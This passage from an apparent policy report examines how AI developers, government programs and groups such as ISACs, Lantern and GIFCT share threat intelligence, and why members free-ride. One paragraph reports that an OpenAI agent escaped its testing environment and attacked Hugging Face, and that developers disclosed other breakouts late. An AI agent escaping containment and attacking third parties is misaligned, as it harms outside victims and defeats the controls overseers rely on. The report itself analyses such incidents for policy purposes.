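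The playbook mainly covers incidents that endanger an AI system or the systems and data connected to it. Like the forum's agreement, it suits cases of stolen access much better than cases like a romance scam, in which the model works normally. Reporting is voluntary, and there is no public count of how many companies have reported incidents.

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program gives reason to doubt that many will, since it was also free and hardly anyone contributed at first. A checklist should be easier to use than the technical format that kept some participants from contributing to it. But CISA needs people to read the answers, and in February 2026 it was still trying to replace staff it had lost. In May, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help policymakers understand how the threat was changing, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled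 top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

### Gold Eagle and software flaws

The clearinghouse began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Pompilio (2026) writes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order aims to strengthen AI-enabled defences and coordinate more closely with industry. The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

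Gold Eagle handles vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers exploit. For instance, an AI developer's model might find one in a program that many hospitals use. The developer submits the flaw through an intake platform that Carnegie Mellon University helped build. Staff check that it is real and that nobody else is already working on it. Engineers from industry and government then rank it against other flaws and work on a fix, which hospitals can install. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that administrators were still building a system to distribute the information without leaks when the White House announced the launch.

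Vulnerabilities differ from intelligence about malicious users in several ways, including the need for secrecy. Anyone who learns of an unpatched flaw can use it to attack, but it loses most of its value to attackers once everybody has installed the fix. A criminal who loses his account can open another the next day, and developers have to find him again. Account records may also identify innocent customers, a privacy risk that sharing a flaw doesn't carry. Gold Eagle can therefore succeed without helping developers track spies and scammers.

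The reports differ on who takes part. The White House (2026) mentions "open-source software partners", which would include the volunteers and companies who maintain freely available programs. Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), reports that the national cyber director included developers of open-source AI models among the participants. Both may be true, but software maintainers can fix flaws in their programs, while companies that release AI models can use the models to look for flaws. The director named no model developers, although a senior official told The Record that the effort would use Anthropic's Mythos.

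*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists further questions that the announcement left open: which infrastructure operators would see the findings, how long participants would have them before everyone else, and whether participants would promise to write or install fixes. The answers also determine how much a free rider can gain.

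A hospital that contributes nothing will still benefit from a fix once the software's maker releases it to all customers. Gold Eagle could delay the hospital's early warning, but it can't easily keep the hospital from using the fix. Waiting is risky, however, because once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. A participant with a week's notice could have tested the fix in advance.

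An AI developer could free-ride in a different way, by letting rivals use their computing power to search for flaws and then applying the resulting fixes to its own servers. Gold Eagle may make that less tempting by preventing two companies from searching the same program, which lowers the cost of taking part. The White House says Gold Eagle uses the government's existing authorities and resources, but hasn't said whether it pays developers for the use of their models.

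In October, AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and some governments and companies took their sites offline to fix them. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds described this in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) in November, noting that testing and installing fixes can take weeks or months after a flaw is found. They also asked for a "coordinated national strategy" but did not mention Gold Eagle, which had launched four months earlier. There may have been progress that the public couldn't see. When the White House announced the launch, it had not published how many flaws the clearinghouse had received or fixed, and those two counts would be the easiest way to judge its progress.

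### A task force without CISA

President Trump announced the White House AI task force on 4 October 2026. He calls it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), it will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force.

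CISA was missing from the announcement, and a month later it was still absent from public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' concern that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be advising the task force privately, and it takes part in Gold Eagle. But power companies and hospitals have dealt with CISA for years. A water utility might hesitate to describe its weakest controls to a body led by the intelligence chief, particularly if it doesn't know who else will see the information.

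When the task force met on 12 November, its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, discussed progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also considered how infrastructure operators could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Express Tribune, relies on an administration statement. The report doesn't specify what counts as an incident, whether reporting would be compulsory or whether other developers would see the reports.

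Some of the pressure for such standards comes from recent incidents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. In some cases, independent researchers had found them first.

A developer has a stronger reason to keep quiet about its own agent attacking a third party than about a foreign spy on its service, because it has to explain why its controls failed. Banning a spy, by contrast, can make it look vigilant. Other developers could learn a lot if it reported the attack quickly, because their test environments may have the same weakness. A legal duty to report could therefore produce information that developers would not share voluntarily.

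The forum's brief of May 2026 warned against mixing compulsory reporting with voluntary sharing, but the task force is discussing both under one heading. Developers could send compulsory reports to a regulator and share voluntary warnings through a separate channel that the regulator can't search. The government would still have to pass on the useful parts of the compulsory reports for other developers to benefit from them.

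Cantwell and Rounds wanted the task force to bring together developers, infrastructure operators and agencies, including CISA. Their letter concentrates on fixing software and controlling AI agents, so their proposal wouldn't fill the gap in sharing intelligence about malicious users. But they did ask for a measurable result, which the plans for an AI-ISAC lack. They want agencies to show that AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a serious flaw and effective protection against it.

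### Britain and the European Union

Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have a dedicated center where AI developers exchange intelligence about malicious users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a general platform for sharing information about cyber threats, and the country's AI Security Institute tests advanced models. The institute may learn about weaknesses that several companies' models share, but its testing doesn't give the companies a channel for exchanging intelligence with each other.

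The EU relies more on compulsory reporting. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. NIS2, a separate cybersecurity law, requires member states to let companies exchange threat information voluntarily. A developer could use both, sending an incident report to the Commission and a list of suspicious addresses to other companies. It would risk a penalty if it didn't file the incident report, but it could read other companies' warnings without sending any of its own, unless the sharing group had a rule against that.

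### AI as critical infrastructure

Another proposal would change AI companies' status instead of creating a center for them. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. There are now 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA manages eight of them. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue in the group's report that so many industries depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread from sector to sector.

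Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give companies access to federal services, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the recipient. It would also give AI developers an official sector, making a sector ISAC a more natural fit.

But the services mostly protect companies from attacks against them, and the report's definition of the sector includes data centers and chips as well as models. Johnson, for example, mentions Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centers. A chip factory worried about sabotage has no information on banned chatbot accounts to share. The developers' investigators could easily become a small part of a very large group.

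Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to eventually cover at least the most advanced models, perhaps through the existing information technology sector. He also expects agencies to fight over which of them should lead. Other industries, such as space and cloud computing, have asked for the same status.

### Who would join and who would pay

| Arrangement | Members or participants | Who pays | What a free-rider loses |
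|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; usually nothing in an ISAC |
| CISA's playbook | Companies that choose to work with CISA | CISA, plus each company's own staff time | Nothing specified |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, software makers and infrastructure operators | Federal agencies; participants' share unclear | Possibly early warning of flaws |
| Task force standards (in progress) | AI developers | Unclear | Depends on whether reporting is compulsory |
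| Existing ISACs | Mostly organisations in each sector | Members' fees, federal grants or both | Usually nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | The members | No published penalty |
| Critical infrastructure status (proposed) | AI companies and their suppliers | Taxpayers, for many services | Nothing specified |

Membership fees are unlikely to keep large developers out of an AI-ISAC, since even $100,000 a year would be trivial for Google. Fees are a bigger obstacle for small hospitals and local water systems, as became clear when the Multi-State ISAC began charging. The administration proposed the AI-ISAC in the same year that it ended federal support for the Multi-State ISAC, so a new center that depended on federal grants could lose them too.

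The answer to Andersen's question about government and industry leadership will also affect how the center can treat free-riders. The 2015 Act doesn't let federal agencies withhold indicators from a company just because it sends none back. A center run by the Department of Homeland Security might therefore have to serve members that share nothing on the same terms as everyone else, at least for the government's indicators. A private center could require contributions, as Daniel's Cyber Threat Alliance does.

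### A new center or existing channels?

The case for a new center is that developers and sector ISACs see different stages of the same attack, and a center with both as members could connect those stages. It could also give smaller developers a place to report, since the forum has only six members.

IT-ISAC argues that the government doesn't need a new body to share what it knows. It points out that attackers use phishing and custom malware as well as AI, and nobody has created an ISAC for either of those. A center that looks at every kind of threat can tell members which ones matter most. Sector ISACs can adapt the advice to their members, and they already exchange intelligence with one another and with the government.

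This argument is convincing from a bank's point of view. A bank's security team would rather have one list of domains to block than an additional list for attacks that used AI. Even an attack run almost entirely by AI agents leaves ordinary traces such as network addresses, which FS-ISAC can already distribute. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

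IT-ISAC's argument is less convincing for developers that want to compare banned accounts. Its statement is mostly about how the government and ISACs share intelligence with each other. A payment detail from a banned account is of little use to most ISAC members, and sending it to hundreds of companies would create privacy risks.

Meserole, the forum's director, favours strengthening developers' existing channels through clearer legal rules and the forum's planned expansion. This would probably be faster than founding a center, because the members have already negotiated their legal terms. It would also leave current members with much influence over who joins and what the public learns. The forum, like IT-ISAC, would benefit if the government built on its existing channels.

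An existing ISAC can also work with an AI developer without waiting for these plans. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, which runs the Multi-State ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments. The pilot will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, so the help could be valuable. But OpenAI is supplying a tool, and the announcement doesn't mention sharing intelligence about OpenAI's malicious users.

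A small link between the forum and the ISACs might achieve much of what a new center could. Developers would keep comparing account details among themselves. When they found an attack on a particular sector, a few analysts could remove the customer information and send the remaining indicators to that sector's ISAC, which already knows how to reach its members. The forum would have to make sure its agreement allowed this, since none of its nine published uses expressly covers warning outsiders. The analysts would also need funding, and most of the organizations they warned would have no information to share in return.

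## How far the ISAC evidence applies to AI developers

Most of the evidence about who contributes to a sharing group comes from banks, local governments and security companies. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI developers, so applying that evidence to them takes some inference. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum are fewer and larger than the members of a typical ISAC, and misuse of their models mostly harms other people. Online platforms such as Facebook, Discord and Roblox also have users who mainly harm others, and two programs through which the platforms share information about such users have published several years of figures.

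### Six members instead of hundreds

A group of six should find it easier to notice a member that never sends anything. If 300 of an ISAC's 1,000 members stay silent, hardly anyone knows which 300. The investigators at six AI companies probably know each other by name, and one of them would eventually point out that a certain company receives intelligence but never sends any. That matters because cooperation in the six-firm example depended on whether members noticed withholding. But small size is only an advantage if members can see who sent what, and the forum hasn't disclosed whether they can.

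When an AI developer shares nothing, its silence should also be easier to interpret than an ISAC member's. A small county may have had nothing to report all year, but a developer with a popular chatbot has almost certainly banned someone the others would want to know about. A lack of staff or software explained much of the silence in the federal indicator program, but it seems an unlikely explanation for companies of this size. It would be more plausible for a startup, if the forum ever admitted one.

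A small group loses more, however, when a member does not report. Most ISAC members could stop reporting without much effect on the total, because a few large contributors supply most of it. If one company in the forum does not report, the group loses perhaps a sixth of what it could have seen, or much more if that company runs the most popular chatbot.

### Who a warning protects

A bank protects its own computers and money when it blocks a malicious domain, but if an AI developer bans a romance scammer, the retirees it protects may never have used its product. The developer may avoid bad publicity or a letter from a regulator, but it also loses a paying customer.

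This weakens the usual reason for sharing, which is to keep receiving other firms' warnings. A developer that hardly benefits from its rivals' warnings loses little if they stop. In the six-firm example, where each warning was worth 1 to every other firm, members that always noticed withholding kept sharing if they valued next month's gains at 60% or more of today's. If each warning is worth only 0.7, that threshold rises to about 86%. At 0.6, the firms gain nothing overall and have no reason to share, even if sharing would greatly benefit the public.

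The difference between banks and developers is one of degree. Banks also protect their customers, and developers suffer directly from some kinds of misuse, such as stolen API keys and attempts to copy their models. The ISAC evidence should apply best to attacks on the developers themselves and least well to ordinary fraud and propaganda. The forum's agreement roughly matches this division, since it covers threats to models but apparently not scammers who use their own accounts. But it also covers dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, where sharing mostly benefits the public.

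### Does self-interest explain the effort against distillation?

Adversarial distillation costs developers customers, so self-interest is an obvious explanation for the unusual amount of joint effort it drew from them.

National security is another reason for developers to share information about distillation. The companies that OpenAI and Anthropic accused of distillation were Chinese, and a copied model could give a rival government abilities that American officials want to keep from it. The Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, so a developer that shared what it knew could also expect some goodwill from the administration.

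A case of distillation by an American company would help show whether developers warn each other mainly out of self-interest or for national security. If the motive is self-interest, they would share warnings just as readily as they do about Chinese companies, because a cheap American copy would take the same customers. If it is national security, they would make less effort. The prominent public cases all involve Chinese companies, which fits the security explanation, but American companies may copy less or settle such disputes through lawyers.

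Developers also publish a good deal about government hackers who use their models to attack others. These hackers may do developers little harm, so narrow self-interest can't explain all of their work. But publishing a report brings credit that a private warning to a competitor doesn't. Self-interest probably explains part of the effort against distillation, though the evidence can't show how much.

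### Following one banned operator

Suppose a man uses developer A's model to run a fake investment scheme that takes $1,000 a day from its victims. A bans him, and the same afternoon he opens an account with developer B, using a new email address and his old bank card. B would normally take 40 days to catch him. If A warns B about the card, B finds the account, watches it and sees enough in five days to ban him under its own rules. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

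If he then gives up, the warning saves his victims $35,000. A might spend $1,000 on an analyst and a lawyer, and it risks accusing the wrong man. B spends a few hundred dollars checking the account and loses a subscriber. B may avoid some embarrassment, but A gets nothing unless B someday shares a useful warning in return. A could gain a little by staying quiet if B became known as the chatbot that criminals use.

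He may also switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can ban him from running on his own computer. Without a warning, he would take $40,000 over the 40 days. The table shows how much of that the warning prevents.

| What he does after B bans him | What he takes in 40 days | What the warning saves |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Loses a day switching to an open-weight model that earns him 30% less | $28,800 | $11,200 |
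| Loses a day switching to an open-weight model that works equally well | $39,000 | $1,000 |

In the last case, even the $1,000 mostly reflects timing, because B would have banned him on day 40 anyway and he would have lost a day switching models then.

The value of a warning depends on how much worse the malicious user's next-best option is. A scammer who needs friendly messages in good English can probably get them from a free model. A group looking for unknown software flaws may have no good substitute for the strongest commercial models, so a warning about that group could be far more valuable.

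Some warnings achieve nothing. The man may have changed his card, phone number and network address, so B can't match him to A's warning. B may have already banned him, or may get the warning after he has finished. If he goes straight from A to an open-weight model on his own computer, B has received the payment details of someone who never used its service.

He still has to meet his victims somewhere and collect their money, so a social media platform or a bank may be able to stop him even when no AI developer can. A's most useful warning might therefore go to one of them instead of to B, much as OpenAI's information about a scam compound went to Meta.

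### Lantern

Platforms already use a similar program, Lantern, to fight child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched it in 2023 after a two-year pilot. When a company finds an offender, it can upload a "signal", such as a web address, the hash of an image or an account name. Other members then check whether the same person or material appears on their services.

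One case in Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* closely resembles the banned operator example. Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual material, and shared Discord usernames and web addresses connected with him. Roblox used these to find and act against alternate accounts linked to a user it had already banned for child exploitation content, and Discord also banned accounts. Some of the signals matched accounts that the two companies had already removed, so those only confirmed earlier decisions.

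The 2025 figures can be compared with those in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at the end of the year | 26 | 31 |
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

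Lantern's contribution rate for 2025 was 48%, or 54% without the three financial institutions, which are only allowed to receive signals. That is far above the 1% and 4% that the federal indicator program recorded in its early years, and about twice the Luxembourg platform's rate, which covers more than six years. The comparison supports the idea that smaller groups do better, but Lantern also chooses its members. Applicants must show that they have staff to review signals and investigate cases, which excludes many organisations that probably would not have contributed.

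The number of accounts that members acted against fell by 69% in 2025, although more companies contributed. The Tech Coalition warns that such changes partly reflect how companies process signals and count the results. Reporting outcomes is voluntary, so the figures are minimums. The kind of signal probably matters too. Members shared 983,602 signals during the year, and 96% were web addresses or hashes. Only 6,941 were pieces of account information, fewer than the year before, and the Tech Coalition wants members to share more. It also wants more recent signals, because companies have often dealt with older activity on their own by the time a signal arrives.

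Those last two problems matter to AI developers because B would need account information to find the scammer A banned. The total number of items members share could rise every year even as warnings of this kind became rarer or arrived too late.

In its 2025 report, Lantern publicly named eight enrolled companies that weren't yet contributing regularly, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom. A company can count as a regular contributor without uploading any signals if it comments on other members' signals or reports what it did with them. By that standard, 23 of the 31 companies contributed regularly in 2025, compared with 12 of 26 in 2024. The 2024 report had shown the logos of 24 enrolled companies and separately listed the 12 that met the standard, so readers could already work out which of the 24 didn't. Publishing the names may have encouraged more companies to contribute, but some had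 also had another year to set up their procedures.

The program has no stated penalty for not sharing information. The Tech Coalition wrote in the 2024 report that it named active companies to recognise them and did not intend to penalise the rest. The Coalition is stricter about how members handle data, and one company had to leave after failing to meet the compliance requirements. An AI sharing group could copy both practices, although naming a member that doesn't share is more awkward when the group has only six members and they fund the organisation that would name them.

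Lantern's members share this information mainly to protect children rather than themselves. So companies will cooperate without a large private gain, at least when nearly everyone condemns the harm and they are under pressure to act on it. A developer that ignores child abuse on its service risks legal trouble and damage to its reputation. Developers face less pressure to act on investment scams, and people agree less about what counts as propaganda, so Lantern's record probably overstates how much developers would share about either.

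Some AI developers already take part in Lantern. It had 35 participants by mid-2026, and Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* shows OpenAI's logo among theirs. But social media companies supplied all 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025. Most of these signals were links to services that create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned a working group where companies that offer AI services would work out what to share and how to use what they receive.

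### The terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a more specialised system. When a member finds a terrorist video or image, it can add the file's hash to a shared database. If someone uploads a matching file to another member's platform, staff there can review it and decide what to do under the platform's own rules.

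According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, including some 123,500 added since the previous report. The 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items, roughly six hashes per item, probably in part because edited copies of a video produce different hashes. Recordings of a single killing in Udaipur, India, account for almost 120,000 hashes. The report's chapter on the database does not give the number of removals that followed or the number of hashes each company supplied.

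GIFCT had 39 members, but it lists only 23 names as using the database or connecting to it, and some are brands of the same company. Anthropic joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), but isn't on that list. The database may not be much use to Anthropic, because a chatbot writes a different text each time, whereas a terrorist video circulates as many copies of one file. Anthropic could still benefit from GIFCT's briefings and its alerts during attacks, which it issued under its incident procedures 14 times in 2025.

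Members must pay annual dues and meet the six criteria in GIFCT's *Membership*, including a public ban on terrorist activity, a way for users to appeal decisions and regular transparency reports. None of the criteria requires a company to contribute hashes. An outside review had recommended a process for expelling companies that broke their commitments, and GIFCT (2022) responded with annual checks that members still met the criteria. A company can pass these checks without adding anything to the database. Members can also leave, as X, one of the founders, did in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

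### Wrongful bans and secrecy

If one company makes a mistake and others copy it, an innocent user can lose several services at once. Before launching Lantern, the Tech Coalition commissioned BSR, a group that advises companies on human rights, to review this risk. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) warned that users could lose accounts without notice over something they had supposedly done on another service, and might have no effective way to appeal. BSR thought gay and transgender people and sex workers were among those at greater risk of false accusations. It also found that some companies might act automatically on signals they hadn't checked.

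Lantern now requires members to review each signal and act only if they find a violation of their own rules. This protects people whom another company has accused by mistake, but it slows the response to real offenders. In the invented example, B watches the scammer for five days before it has its own evidence, and he takes another $5,000 in that time. If B banned accounts on A's word alone, it would prevent that loss but also ban every innocent customer whom A reported by mistake.

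Corrections depend partly on the company that made the mistake. A Lantern member can delete only the signals it uploaded itself, so if Meta reports the wrong person, Discord can ignore the signal but can't remove it. GIFCT lets members comment on each other's hashes, but only about 2% of hashes had received feedback by the end of 2025. Most of that feedback agreed with the original label, which is some evidence that those labels are accurate, but it doesn't show whether the rest are.

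GIFCT's critics object to secrecy as well as to errors. Douek (2020) warned in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that companies could jointly decide what people may say online in a way "just as problematic as an unaccountable monopoly". In slides from 2021, Douek pointed out that outsiders didn't know what was in GIFCT's database, that people had no remedy for mistakes, and that 72% of the database fell under "glorification", a term without a clear definition. By the end of 2025, glorification made up about 76% of the labels that describe behaviour. The legal scholar Daphne Keller called the database a "totally opaque, really powerful system" applying rules that aren't law, according to Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*.

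The definition of terrorism can also change. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* notes that the United States designated several drug cartels as terrorist organisations in early 2025, and Canada followed. GIFCT uses its own criteria instead of any single government's list, which gives it some protection from such changes. Definitions would be even harder to settle for a channel for reporting propagandists, because companies and governments disagree about which political campaigns are deceptive.

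The programs have reasons to keep some things secret. BSR cautioned that abusers could use published details to manipulate Lantern, and that openness might expose companies to legal scrutiny and so discourage them from joining. It suggested giving some information only to selected outsiders. These are good reasons to hide the signals and detection methods, but weaker reasons to hide how many members contribute, which Lantern publishes every year.

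Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) reports another defence of sharing. A participant in a discussion the Initiative held accepted that sharing puts people's rights at risk but thought the risks of not sharing were probably larger, particularly for children. That argument is persuasive for child abuse, where a missed warning can leave a child with an abuser, but less so for misleading political posts, where a wrongful ban may do more harm than the posts.

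AI developers would face these problems with less evidence to check. A platform that receives the hash of a video can look at its own copy, but B may find only ordinary conversations in a suspected scammer's account. One Lantern rule would limit the damage. When the suspected offender is a child, members take extra steps to verify that sharing is justified and send the signal only to the company directly involved. Developers could do the same for weaker suspicions, but A often won't know which company its banned user has gone to.

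### The arrangements compared

Of these arrangements, Lantern most resembles what AI developers would need to counter fraud, because its members share details about abusive users and mostly protect people outside the group. The forum is closer to an ISAC when its members warn each other about attacks on their own models.

| Arrangement | Members | What they share | Who mainly benefits | Who can see contributions | Penalty for silence |
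|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACs | From dozens to thousands of organisations | Technical indicators and attackers' methods | The members | Often only the center's staff | Usually none |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Model flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities | Members for attacks on models; the public for dangerous capabilities | Not disclosed | None published |
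| Lantern | 35 technology and financial companies | Web addresses, hashes, keywords and account details linked to child abuse | Children | The public, through yearly counts and the names of inactive members | None, apart from being named |
| GIFCT's hash database | Up to 23 of GIFCT's 39 members | Hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents | Victims and the public | No published count for each company | None published |
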